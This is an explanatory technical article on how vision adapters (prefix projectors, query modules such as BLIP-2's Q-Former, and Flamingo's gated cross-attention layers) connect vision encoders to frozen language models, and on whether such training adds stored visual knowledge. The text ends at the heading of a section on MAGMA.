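# Vision adapters for frozen language models, and the visual knowledge they add

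## What a frozen language model is, and what an image could add to it

A vision adapter is a trained module, usually a small one, that connects a vision encoder to a language model. The vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers. The language model is a neural network trained on text alone, and in many designs its weights stay unchanged during the adapter's training. The combined system can caption a photograph or answer questions about it. Whether it also gains better knowledge of how things look in general depends on what one means by knowledge and on which weights the training changed.

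### Language models and vision encoders

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training. The language model used in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) is fairly typical. It has 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and each token passes through the network as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

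The network is nearly always a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers whose characteristic operation is attention. At each position in the text, an attention layer forms a weighted sum of vectors from that position and the earlier ones. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed at the current position matches the "key" computed at each position in the sum. In the unfinished sentence "The colour of an emperor penguin's belly is", attention allows the vector at "is" to pick up information from "colour", "penguin" and "belly".

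From the last vector the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such predictions, which Vo (2026) writes as follows in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. If a model gives "white" a high probability after the sentence above, its weights in effect hold that fact about penguins, even though the training procedure isn't designed to teach such facts. The fact can only have come from text.

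A vision encoder produces a comparable sequence of vectors from an image. In one common design, the network cuts the image into square patches, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels, and maps each patch to a vector. It then runs attention over all the patches, so that each final vector reflects both its patch and the surroundings. Developers often train such encoders on captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar vectors, which means the features already line up with language to some degree. A particular language model still can't use them directly, because they may have the wrong number of dimensions and do not lie where that model's word embeddings lie. The adapter has to convert them into vectors the model can use.

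### Freezing, and the reasons for it

To train a network, one measures its error on an example and works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. This quantity is the gradient. One then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Freezing a network means skipping that last step for its weights.

Gradients can still pass through a frozen network. In the function y = 3x, we can calculate how y changes with x while keeping the 3 fixed, and the frozen weights are like the 3. An error in a caption can therefore be traced back through every layer of the language model to the image-derived vectors at its input, and from there to the adapter, whose weights do change. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues used this method to train an image encoder from scratch through a frozen language model, in a system they named Frozen. In *Fitting Vision Adapters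 at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder as well and trained only the connection between it and the language model.

One reason to freeze a language model is to reduce the computing resources needed for training. Lee and colleagues trained a connecting module with about 50 million parameters, or 0.007% of the 743 billion in GLM-5.2, the language model they attached it to. Training still has to run calculations forwards and backwards through the whole model, but the hardware no longer needs to hold gradients and optimiser records for the frozen weights. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient and Versatile Visual Knowledge Integration into Pre-Trained Language Models*, measured 30.9 gigabytes of memory for their adapter, compared with 80.0 for an earlier method that tunes all the weights.

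Another reason to freeze the language model is that captioned images can be scarce compared with plain text. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had about three million image-caption pairs. When they also trained the language model's weights, its accuracy on questions about photographs, with no worked examples, fell from 29.5% to 24.0%. They attribute the drop to the large model generalising worse when trained on so little paired data.

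Meta trained the vision layers for Llama 3 on about six billion image-text pairs, so a shortage of data cannot have been its reason for keeping the language model frozen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives other reasons, including that freezing guarantees that performance on text-only tasks will not suffer. Training the language model on images can damage that performance. In *CogVLM*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023) trained a language model directly on captioned web images and tracked its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice text exam covering dozens of academic subjects. After 2,500 steps the score had fallen to 24.9, about what guessing among four options would yield. This is an extreme case because the training data were all captions, but milder training also does some damage. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque, reports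 that making 17% of the training data text-only reduced the loss of text ability in Basque, but a considerable loss remained. *LinguDistill* (2026) also describes erosion of language ability as a frequent result of multimodal fine-tuning, and its remedy is to use the original language model as a teacher.

Wang and colleagues observed that systems that only feed image features into a frozen language model's input did noticeably worse than LLaVA-1.5, which had nearly the same size and training data but updated its language weights during training. Lee and colleagues note that most current vision-language models are made by training the vision and language parts together. The frozen design is still used, and it is unusually convenient for research because any gains must come from the adapter and the image.

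### Three meanings of "adding visual knowledge"

Suppose someone wants a system to name the colour of an emperor penguin's belly, which is white. Images could help in three different ways.

The system might read the colour from a picture. A user supplies a photograph of a penguin from the front and asks what colour its belly is. The encoder must detect the white area, the adapter must pass that information on in a form the language model can use, and the language model must name the colour. This requires no prior knowledge of penguins, and if someone had edited the photograph to make the belly green, the right answer would be "green".

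Or the system might link what is in the picture to a fact learned from text. Suppose the question is what colour the penguin's belly is, but the photograph shows only its black back. The image can still establish that the bird is an emperor penguin, and the language model may have learned that emperor penguins have white bellies. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues give an example in which their system was shown a photograph of an airplane, asked who invented it, and answered with the Wright brothers. The captions used in training had people's names replaced by general words such as "person", so the names must have come from the language model's earlier training on text. If the language model has learned the wrong colour for penguin bellies, a clearer view of the penguin's back will not help.

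The remaining possibility is stored visual knowledge, the visual facts that a model can produce without a picture in its input. If a user types only "What colour is an emperor penguin's belly?", the answer has to come from the weights. One might hope that images would fill a gap in text here, since writers seldom state what everybody can see. Zhang and colleagues mention that BERT, an early text-only model, predicts "red" as the colour of a banana.

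Much of the research concerns visual commonsense, which is widely shared knowledge of how kinds of things look, such as their usual colour, shape, material or relative size. *ImageNetVC* (Xia, Dong and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with visual information that is specific to a single image. Its annotators looked at 50 photographs of each category and wrote a question and answer about a feature that the photographs share and that fits everyday understanding. One example is "What is the color of a Samoyed's body?", answered "White". The same question can test any of the three abilities, depending on what accompanies it. It tests stored knowledge when asked in text alone, but with a photograph of the dog it may test only the ability to read a picture. A higher score on a visual commonsense benchmark can therefore show that a model has stored something new only if the model was tested without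 pictures.

### Why untouched weights leave text-only answers unchanged

For a purely frozen design, one of the three meanings can be ruled out without an experiment. Lee and colleagues write the probability of an answer a, given an image x and a question q, in this form:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z ; emb(q)]), where Z = P(E(x))

Here E is the vision encoder, P is the adapter, Z is the sequence of vectors that the adapter makes from the image, emb(q) is the embedded question, and f is the frozen language model. Now take the image away. There is no Z, and what remains is

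p(a | q) = f(a | emb(q))

The adapter P does not appear in this expression, so training it longer or on more pictures cannot change the result. If the original language model gave "white" a probability of 0.6 for the penguin's belly, the extended model also gives 0.6, even if the adapter has since been trained on a million photographs of penguins. A frozen design can enable the model to read pictures and connect them to facts learned from text, but it cannot add to the model's stored visual knowledge.

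However, the argument holds only if the input and the path that text takes through the network stay the same, as well as the weights. Some designs that add many new weights still meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues added a second set of attention and feed-forward weights to every layer, but only image positions use them. Text positions use the original weights, so the model behaves like the original when the input contains no image. Llama 3 has new layers between the old ones that let text positions attend to image features. It also behaves like the original when there is no image, provided the new layers then do nothing.

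Zhang and colleagues also froze all the original weights, but their adapter does change the model's answers to text questions. They inserted new layers into the path of the text itself, and when a question arrives without a picture, their system searches a bank of images for suitable ones and feeds in their features. Accuracy on questions about the colours of objects rose by roughly 30%. The system still uses a picture, even though the user did not provide it, and the new layers could also learn from the words of the training captions, so this result is not a counterexample. Knowing that a system's original weights are frozen is therefore not enough to determine what it can do without a picture.

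Once training changes the language model's own weights, its text-only answers may improve, get worse or stay the same, and logic alone can't determine which. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identified a direction in the models' internal vectors that runs between vision and language, and removed it while the models worked on problems posed purely in text. Performance collapsed on navigation problems, which call for spatial imagery, but was largely unaffected on logic problems. Comparisons with the original language models indicated that visual training had introduced this structure in some cases and strengthened an existing one in others. But a model could get better at following a route described in words without learning visual facts such as the colour of a penguin's belly. The natural way to test whether visual training adds such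 facts is to compare a vision-language model with the text-only model from which its developers built it, giving both the same questions without pictures.

### The blind control

Tests that do include pictures have a related problem. Suppose a system is given the photograph of the penguin from the front and answers "white". It may have read the colour from the image, or its language model may have given the answer it would have given anyway. The usual safeguard is a blind control, in which researchers run the same test with the image removed, blacked out or replaced. The difference between the two scores estimates what the image contributed.

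Text alone can account for much of a model's score on a visual benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions about images from many academic disciplines, Lee and colleagues report 56.8% for GLM-5.2 with its adapter. Without the images, the same system still scores 42.3%, while random guessing would give 12.2%. The system can therefore get most of its score from the text, using knowledge the model already had or clues in the wording of the questions and options.

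A purely frozen system with the image removed and the rest of the prompt unchanged is just the original language model, so the blind score is also that model's score. If training has changed the language weights, the blind score describes the altered model, and only a matched comparison with the original shows how the two differ. When the image is blacked out instead, the adapter still sends vectors to the language model. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a version of their system only on black images. Such a system can still learn a fixed set of input vectors that steers the language model towards the right style of answer, so comparing it with the version trained on real images separates that benefit from the information in the pictures.

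Researchers have applied these controls in several kinds of study. Some studies ask text-only models what things look like, ask the same questions with and without a relevant picture, or remove the images from standard benchmarks. Others compare matched pairs on text alone, repeat the training with a different encoder or with certain words withheld, or trace where visual information is lost inside the network.

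## Turning an image into a prefix the language model can read

The layers of a language model process any vectors of the right length in the same way, whether or not they come from its embedding table. The simplest vision adapters therefore turn the image into a few such vectors and put them before the text, where they act like word embeddings. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues called this sequence of vectors a visual prefix, and their system, Frozen, is a clear example.

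### How Frozen makes and trains its prefix

Frozen's vision encoder is an NF-ResNet-50, a convolutional network that passes small learned filters over the image instead of applying attention to patches. It averages its final features over the whole image to produce one vector. A linear map then converts that vector into 8,192 numbers, which Frozen splits into two prefix vectors of 4,096 numbers each, matching the width of the language model. An image therefore takes up as much of the input as two tokens. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also tried one and four vectors. Two worked best, although they expected the best number to depend on the rest of the design.

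The training data are images with captions. Call the prefix vectors i₁ and i₂, the tokens of the caption y₁, y₂, … and their embeddings t₁, t₂, …. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and its linear map, together written v, to maximise the probability of the caption y given the image x:

log p(y | x) = Σₗ log p(yₗ | i₁, i₂, t₁, …, tₗ₋₁), where (i₁, i₂) = v(x)

For the caption "an airplane flying over a blue sky", the language model has to predict "an" from the two prefix vectors alone, then "airplane" from the prefix and "an", and so on. It could predict "sky" from "flying over a blue" without the prefix, but it could not predict "airplane" from "an" alone. The encoder can therefore raise the probability of "airplane" only by putting information about airplanes into i₁ and i₂.

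The signal that teaches the encoder to do this is the gradient at each prefix vector:

gₖ = Σₗ ∂ log p(yₗ | i₁, i₂, t₁, …, tₗ₋₁) / ∂iₖ

Each term gives the direction in which iₖ should move to make one word of the caption more probable. The sum then passes back into the encoder and changes its weights. Performance on held-out captions usually peaked after a single pass through the data, which took about 12 hours.

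After training, the image prefix can also appear later in the prompt. Frozen's language model encodes the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so a prompt can contain several images with text between them. A user can then give worked examples, each with a picture, a question and its answer, before asking about a new picture.

### The prefix as a prompt

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe their method, Frozen, as a form of prefix tuning. Ordinary prefix tuning uses gradients to find a sequence of input vectors that makes a frozen language model perform a task, such as summarising. The vectors work like a written instruction, except that they needn't correspond to any words. They are the same for every input, whereas Frozen computes them from the image.

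A visual prefix can therefore carry instructions as well as content. For example, when asked without examples who invented the airplane, Frozen wrote that an aerospace engineer had, in the style of its training captions, which leave out names. It produced the Wright brothers only after two examples that named the inventor of a pictured object, and even then Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had to pick the answer from about five attempts.

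More recently, Lee and colleagues trained their projector on answers that came with an empty reasoning section, and the language model then largely stopped reasoning when it received an image. *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, from the company Baseten, describes a closely related run in which the first four batches of 512 responses contained no reasoning at all. Further training, with rewards for well-formed and correct answers, brought the reasoning back. Both stages of training changed only the projector's weights, so they could only have affected the reasoning through the image vectors. Lee and colleagues compare such learned behaviour to an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger instruction can override.

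### What the picture was worth in 2021

Because of this double role, Frozen's scores mean little unless compared with those of the version trained on blacked-out images, which amounts to ordinary prefix tuning. The table gives percentage accuracy with zero, one and four worked examples. VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, and OK-VQA's questions also require outside knowledge.

| Version of Frozen | VQAv2: 0, 1, 4 examples | OK-VQA: 0, 1, 4 examples |
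|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5, 35.7, 38.2 | 5.9, 9.7, 12.6 |
| Language model fine-tuned | 24.0, 28.2, 29.2 | 4.2, 4.1, 4.6 |
| Trained on blacked-out images | 26.2, 33.5, 33.3 | 3.3, 7.2, 0.0 |
| Whole system trained from scratch | 0, 0, 0 | not reported |
| Frozen language model of 400 million parameters | not reported | 4.0, 5.9, 6.6 |

On VQAv2 with no examples, access to the image added 3.3 points to Frozen's score (29.5, against 26.2 for the blind version). It added 2.2 points with one example and 4.9 with four. Going from zero to four examples raised the score by 8.7 points with images, but the blind version also gained 7.1. Evidently, most of what Frozen learned from the examples was how to answer this kind of question, which it could learn without images.

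The fine-tuned version did worse than the blind one at every number of examples, so fine-tuning on captions hurt performance more than the images helped, at least with three million pairs. The version trained from scratch scored zero because it had only learned to caption. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues infer that the ability to switch from captions to answers comes from the enormous text corpus, in which questions followed by answers are reasonably common.

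The image helped more when the training data included VQAv2's own training questions. Frozen then reached 48.4% accuracy, 9.3 points above the 39.1% of a blind version with the same training. Oscar, a specialised system of the time that also used those questions, scored 73.8%. Frozen was far behind the best systems of its day, and Tsimpoukelli and colleagues presented it as a proof of concept.

With four examples, the large language model scored 12.6% on OK-VQA and the small one 6.6%. Both had learned from the same text, so a natural explanation is that the larger model retained more facts, but it may also have made better use of the examples or the prefix. The blind version scored 0.0 with four examples, which looks like a breakdown, so I would not treat the 12.6-point gap as a measure of what the image adds. The gap was about 2.5 points with zero examples and with one.

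Another experiment shows that the prefix carries information that text could not supply. The researchers gave Frozen pictures of two kinds of object, labelled with the invented names "dax" and "blicket", then asked it to name a new picture. With one, three and five pictures of each kind, it was right 53.4%, 57.9% and 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they removed the images at test time, accuracy was between 45% and 49%. With five invented names, however, Frozen did not do significantly better than chance.

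### Training less and less

Frozen trained a whole vision encoder from scratch, using only the three million captioned images. An obvious alternative is to take a pretrained encoder, freeze it along with the language model, and train only the linear map.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) did this with several encoders and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They call the method LiMBeR. With an NF-ResNet-50 and two prefix vectors, as in Frozen, the map turns 2,048 numbers into 8,192, so it has about 16.8 million weights. Freezing the encoder did not lower accuracy on VQAv2 (27.6% with no examples, against 27.2% when they tuned it). For other encoders, they kept the features of separate image regions instead of averaging them, which gave prefixes of 144 or 196 vectors.

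Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried used only one prefix vector in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023). Their system, FROMAGe, joins a frozen CLIP encoder, which had learned to match images with captions, to OPT, a frozen language model with 6.7 billion parameters. To let it answer with pictures too, they added one special token to the vocabulary and two more linear maps. The system uses these maps to compare the model's internal vector at that token with the vectors of stored images, and retrieves the best match.

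All of this takes 5.5 million trained weights, which is consistent with an image vector of 1,024 numbers. The map into the language model would then have 1,024 × 4,096, or about 4.2 million, weights, and the two retrieval maps into a 256-dimensional space would have the other 1.3 million. Training took one day on one graphics processor. On VQAv2 with no examples, FROMAGe scored 28.5%, compared with 25.5% for a re-implementation of Frozen. The comparison isn't quite fair to Frozen's design, because FROMAGe uses CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captioned images.

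FROMAGe also independently tests the decision to freeze the language model. Koh and colleagues trained a smaller version, with 1.3 billion parameters, once with the language model frozen and once with it tuned. Tuning lowered the error on captions, including captions held out from training, but made the model much worse at other tasks. Its accuracy in choosing the right image to finish an illustrated story fell from 12.8% to 6.2%. Its accuracy in picking the right answer out of 100 in a dialogue about an image fell from 14.6% to 1.0%, the level of random choice. Caption error alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an adapter succeeds.

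### One vector for every patch

A single vector that summarises the whole image is likely to lose fine detail. Most later projectors therefore keep the encoder's separate patch vectors and convert each one with the same weights.

Consider an image of 336 by 336 pixels cut into patches of 14 by 14. There are 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. If the encoder describes each patch with 1,024 numbers and the language model has a width of 4,096, a linear projector computes

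zⱼ = W xⱼ + b, for j = 1, …, 576

where xⱼ is the vector for patch j, and zⱼ is the vector that enters the language model. The matrix W has 4,096 × 1,024 = 4,194,304 weights, about 4.2 million, and b adds another 4,096. Because all patches share W, the count would be the same for ten patches or ten thousand.

The drawback is that the image now takes up 576 input positions, compared with two in Frozen. In a language model that accepts 2,048 tokens, three such images would leave only 320 positions for text. The longer input also requires more computation. With 100 text tokens, an attention layer that compares each position only with itself and earlier ones processes 5,050 pairs. Adding the image in front brings the total to 676 positions and about 229,000 pairs, some 45 times as many, although the work in the other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the length.

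Larger images need even more positions. According to Baseten's model card *GLM-5.2-Vision (NVFP4)*, the encoder can split one image into as many as 16,384 patches. The projector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector, leaving at most 4,096 positions. The language model accepts about a million tokens, so about 256 images of that size would fill its context window.

Many projectors now have two layers instead of one. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, give the usual form, which is that of the LLaVA models:

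f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here φ is a smooth non-linear function applied to each number separately. It keeps the two layers from collapsing into a single linear map, so the projector can respond to combinations of features within a patch, for instance by producing some output only when two features are both strong. In the example above, W₂ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which brings the total to about 21 million weights. The projector of Lee and colleagues has the same form. It takes in 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 numbers for each group of four patches and outputs 6,144, which requires 49.5 million weights.

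The second layer seems to help a little. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), replacing a linear projector with a two-layer one raised the average benchmark score from 77.2 to 78.1 while doubling the number of weights from 13.5 to 27 million. Gröger and colleagues found a similar gap (39.9 versus 41.6) with a language model of one billion parameters, but it disappeared when they gave both projectors a better starting point. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that in newer models trained on text and images together, the projector shrinks or disappears.

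### What a patch-by-patch map cannot do

A projector of this kind computes zⱼ from xⱼ alone, however many layers it has, so it cannot compare two patches. If the question is which of two cups is larger, the projector can pass on what the encoder recorded about each cup, but it cannot combine the two. Either the encoder has already made the comparison, which is possible because its attention runs over all patches, or the frozen language model has to make it with attention layers that learned only to relate words.

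A single large linear map from all 576 patch vectors to all 576 prefix vectors would let every output depend on every patch. But it would need 576 × 576 times as many weights as W, or about 1.4 trillion, which is more than the largest language model discussed here has. The projector stays small by applying the same weights to each patch separately, so it cannot compare patches. It also cannot adjust to the question, which it never receives, or drop patches of empty sky to shorten the prefix. Query modules, which gather information from all the patches into a fixed number of vectors, address some of these limitations.

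The language model's attention normally covers only earlier positions, so the vector for the top left corner of an image can't draw on anything below it. Lee and colleagues tested whether this matters by training four projectors for a language model with 14 billion parameters. In two of the runs, image positions could attend to one another in both directions. They also varied whether the image vectors came at the start of the input or inside the user's message. Final accuracy on MMMU-Pro ranged only from 32.5% to 33.6%. They ran each configuration only once, but the result suggests that the direction of attention among image positions is not the main obstacle.

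### How exact the translation has to be

The captioning objective rewards any vector that leads the language model to the right words, whether or not that vector lies near a word embedding. The projector therefore need not find a word for each patch. *AlignVLM* (2025) points out that an ordinary multilayer projector learns all its weights from scratch, with no particular bias towards the language model's word embeddings.

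The image vectors in the finished GLM-5.2 adapter do not resemble word embeddings. For each one, Lee and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary for the embedding closest in direction. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. *LangBridge* (2025) reports that projectors gradually learn to place image features close to the subspace spanned by the matching text embeddings. Both findings can hold, since a mixture of many word embeddings may be far from each of them. AlignVLM and LangBridge deliberately build such mixtures by making every image vector a weighted combination of word embeddings. *LatentLens* (2026) compared image vectors with the internal vectors that words acquire in the context of a sentence. It found most of the image vectors interpretable at every layer, which suggests that they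 carry recognisable meaning even though they do not match entries in the embedding table.

Gröger and colleagues argue that training the projector achieves only a coarse alignment. In the standard recipe, developers train the projector on 558,000 captioned images with the language model frozen, and then train both together. Gröger and colleagues found that 10 to 20% of the captions gave most of the benefit. They also averaged two projectors trained on different datasets from the same starting weights, and the resulting system did slightly better than either. Averaging two projectors that started from different random weights failed completely.

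They then skipped the captions altogether. Their method, PORTAL, computes a projector from summary statistics. It finds the 512 directions in which image features vary most, does the same for word embeddings, and pairs them off in order of size:

W₁ = Vₜ diag(σₜ / σₛ) Vₛᵀ, b₁ = μₜ − W₁μₛ

The columns of Vₛ and Vₜ are the main directions of the image features and the word embeddings, σₛ and σₜ are the spreads along those directions, and μₛ and μₜ are the averages. The formula only gives the image vectors roughly the same location and spread as word embeddings. There is no reason to expect the direction in which images vary most to mean the same as the direction in which words vary most. Still, after the joint training stage, systems that started from this formula reached between 96% and 106% of the usual score.

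This is less relevant to frozen language models because the second stage changed the language model's weights. Even a projector with random weights reached 82% to 100% of the usual score after that stage, so joint training can evidently make up for a very bad start. When the language model stays frozen throughout training, the projector has to do all the adapting.

In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) compared training only a three-layer projector with also training small additions to the language model's weights. They used three-dimensional objects described by coloured points, not photographs, and trained each system for 16 hours on one graphics processor. With all three language models, the projector-only systems were generally at least as accurate at naming objects, partly because they got through about twice as many examples in the same time. For an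 equal number of examples, they were ahead on one benchmark and behind on the other. The encoder had also already learned to match objects with text and images, which presumably made the projector's job easier. The result is in some tension with the weaker performance of such frozen designs that Wang and colleagues observed, but naming a single object may be less demanding for the language model.

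### Starting from another model's projector

A developer adding vision to a new language model can often find a vision encoder with a projector already trained for another language model. Lee and colleagues took theirs from Kimi K2.6. Its projector produces vectors suited to Kimi's embedding space, which GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3 models they also tested cannot use directly. But the models' vocabularies overlap, so the shared tokens can be used to translate from Kimi's embedding space to another model's.

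For each of 95,369 shared tokens, let sₜ be its embedding in the source model and rₜ its embedding in the receiving model. Lee and colleagues looked for the matrix W and vector c that best turn one into the other, by minimising

Σₜ ‖W sₜ + c − rₜ‖² / Σₜ ‖rₜ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, and solving it takes minutes. Since the last step of the old projector is itself linear, of the form W₂h + b₂, the two steps merge into one:

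W(W₂h + b₂) + c = (WW₂)h + (Wb₂ + c)

The new projector therefore has the same structure as the old one and needs no extra layer. Training starts from these weights instead of random ones.

The fit was poor. A perfect map would have an error of 0, and a map that sent every token to zero would have an error of 1. For maps from Kimi to the Qwen3 models, the error on validation tokens was between 0.77 and 0.89, so the best map accounted for only 11 to 23% of the squared length of the embeddings. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual embeddings was between 0.36 and 0.50.

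So these models' word embeddings are not rotated or stretched versions of one another, and one can't expect linear algebra alone to move a projector between them. Lee and colleagues describe the result as a coarse orientation and leave the rest to training. The map is also fitted to word embeddings but applied to image vectors, so even a good fit on words might not carry over if Kimi's image vectors resemble words as little as GLM-5.2's do. But the poor fit does not show that the models represent the world differently, since it concerns only the embedding tables and not the layers above them.

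It's unclear whether the head start makes much difference. All the Qwen3 runs used it, and their training error still plateaued for a long time before falling sharply. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the plateau lasted about 650 to 1,230 steps, depending on the attention and placement settings. Removing the images during that time raised the error from about 0.9 to 4.0, so the projector was already passing on useful information. For GLM-5.2, Baseten reports a similar sudden drop around step 900 with a randomly initialised projector, whereas the later run with the alignment began at a low error and improved smoothly. But the two runs also differed in their data and training settings, so the smoother start can't be attributed to the alignment alone.

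## Adapters that select image features or add new layers

The main alternatives to a patch-by-patch projector are query modules and new layers trained inside the language model, next to the frozen ones. The new layers give the adapter far more capacity. Some also act on text, so whether the model still answers text-only questions exactly as before depends on the design.

### BLIP-2: collecting features with learned queries

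Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, placed a query module with 188 million weights between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model. The module, which they named the Q-Former, starts from 32 query vectors of 768 numbers each. These vectors are themselves learned weights, and they are the same for every image. Each query qᵢ collects information from the image features xⱼ through cross-attention, which in its standard form computes

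oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(Qqᵢ · Kxⱼ / √d) / Σₖ exp(Qqᵢ · Kxₖ / √d)

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors Qqᵢ and Kxⱼ. Each query's weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1, so a query that matches only the patches showing a dog's fur returns roughly an average of those patches. Self-attention layers also let the 32 queries exchange information, so the module can compare different parts of the image.

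The output is 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers, regardless of the image's size. That is less than a tenth of the 257 × 1,024 = 263,168 numbers that one of the encoders, from CLIP, produces.

Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former in two stages, the first without the language model. The Q-Former has a second half that processes text and shares self-attention layers with the first half. The first stage used captioned images and three losses at once.

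The contrastive loss teaches the module to match images with captions. If zᵢ is the output of query i and t is a vector that summarises the caption, the similarity between image and caption is that of the best-matching query:

s = maxᵢ sim(zᵢ, t)

Training raises s for true pairs relative to mismatched pairs from the same batch. During this task, the queries and the text cannot attend to each other, so that information cannot leak from the caption into the queries.

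For the generation loss, the text half generates the caption one token at a time. Text positions can attend to the queries and to earlier text, but not to the image features, so all the image information used in the caption must pass through the 32 queries. The third loss, image-text matching, trains the model to decide whether a caption belongs to an image. Li and colleagues included wrong captions that are hard to tell from the right one.

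In the second stage, a linear map converts the 32 outputs to the width of a frozen language model, which receives them as a visual prefix. The training objective is the same as in Frozen. Training the largest model on 129 million images took less than nine days on 16 graphics processors for both stages together.

Without the first stage, accuracy on VQAv2 with no worked examples was substantially lower. With OPT as the language model, accuracy also fell sharply as training went on. Li and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training. But OPT's weights were frozen, so the decline must have come from changes in the prefix, which may have increasingly acted as an instruction to write captions.

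### What a small number of vectors can leave out

All of these losses reward information that helps to match or write a caption. If the caption of a photograph is "a dog on a beach", the losses do little to make the queries keep the colour of the dog's collar. The 32 vectors are also fixed before the question is known, so if they don't include the collar's colour, the language model can only guess when asked about it.

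Li and colleagues addressed this by giving the question to the Q-Former as well when they fine-tuned the system on question answering. The best version reached 82.2% on VQAv2, but they also trained the vision encoder and used VQAv2's own training questions, so it's unclear how much giving the Q-Former the question helped. Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *HAFI-VLM* that the same limitation exists one step earlier, because an ordinary vision encoder produces the same features whatever the question. Their system lets the question's text influence what the encoder extracts.

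The clearest evidence of a loss comes from documents. In *NVLM*, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a query module of this general kind helped with captions for ordinary photographs but made it harder to transcribe dense text. They blame the mixing of patch features, which can destroy the spatial relations between patches. A scanned page is an extreme case because nearly every patch matters and their order is essential. The finding doesn't show whether the colour or material of a large object would also get lost.

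When there is no image, BLIP-2 puts nothing in front of the text, so its output is exactly that of the original language model.

### Flamingo: new layers behind a closed gate

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) also starts with a query module, called a resampler, which turns the features of an image or video into 64 vectors. They compared it with a plain transformer and a multilayer network on five benchmarks. For each module, they divided the result on each benchmark by the best earlier result and averaged these ratios. The resampler scored 70.7, the transformer 66.7 and the multilayer network 66.6.

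The 64 vectors don't enter the language model's input sequence. New blocks between the frozen layers let text positions attend to them instead. If h is the vector at a text position and Z the set of image vectors, a block computes

u = h + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(h, Z)

h′ = u + tanh(β) · FeedForward(u)

Each block has its own gates α and β, which are single learned numbers that start at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the first line gives u = h and the second gives h′ = u, so the vector leaves the block unchanged. At the start of training, the whole system therefore produces the same output as the original language model.

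One might worry that a closed gate would never open. Let g be the gradient of the error at u. The gradient for the gate is then

∂(error)/∂α = (1 − tanh²α) · g · CrossAttention(h, Z)

At α = 0 the first factor is 1, so training can change α. The gradients for the weights inside the attention layer contain the factor tanh(α), which is zero at first, so these weights begin to change only after the gate has opened a little. At α = 0.1, for instance, the layer adds about 10% of its output to h. The frozen layers therefore never receive large random signals from untrained ones. Removing the gates lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable.

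The new layers slow training and add many weights. Alayrac and colleagues built three versions, on language models with 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest has a new block before every layer, and the largest before every seventh. In tests on the smallest, using a block only at every fourth layer sped up training by 66% and lowered the score by 1.9 points, while using a single block in the middle lowered it by 10.9. Even with the wider spacing, the largest version has 10.2 billion trained weights, 54 times as many as BLIP-2.

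With no worked examples in its prompts, BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on VQAv2, against 56.3% for Flamingo, whose prompts included two examples with the pictures removed. On OK-VQA, Flamingo scored higher, with 50.6% to BLIP-2's 45.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Flamingo's 70-billion-parameter language model contains more knowledge than BLIP-2's 11-billion-parameter one.

An experiment by Alayrac and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They replaced the small version's language model with one trained on a smaller and less carefully filtered body of text, and kept the visual training the same. Accuracy on OK-VQA, with four examples, fell from 42.1% to 34.4%. However, accuracy on VQAv2, where most questions need little outside knowledge, fell almost as much in proportion, from 55.8% to 47.1%. The better text may therefore have improved the model's general ability to answer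 questions as well as its factual knowledge.

Flamingo also improves when the prompt includes worked examples. With 32 of them, the largest version's score on VQAv2 rose from 56.3% to 67.6%, whereas BLIP-2 did not improve with examples. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. Each BLIP-2 training example paired one image with one text, while Flamingo's data included 43 million web pages with images and text in their original order.

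Without an image, Flamingo gives exactly the original language model's output only if one closes the gates or skips the new blocks. The attention step has nothing to attend to, but the feed-forward step would still change the text vectors because β is no longer zero after training. Dai and colleagues describe turning the gates on for tasks with images and off for text-only tasks.

### MAGMA: small layers that also process text

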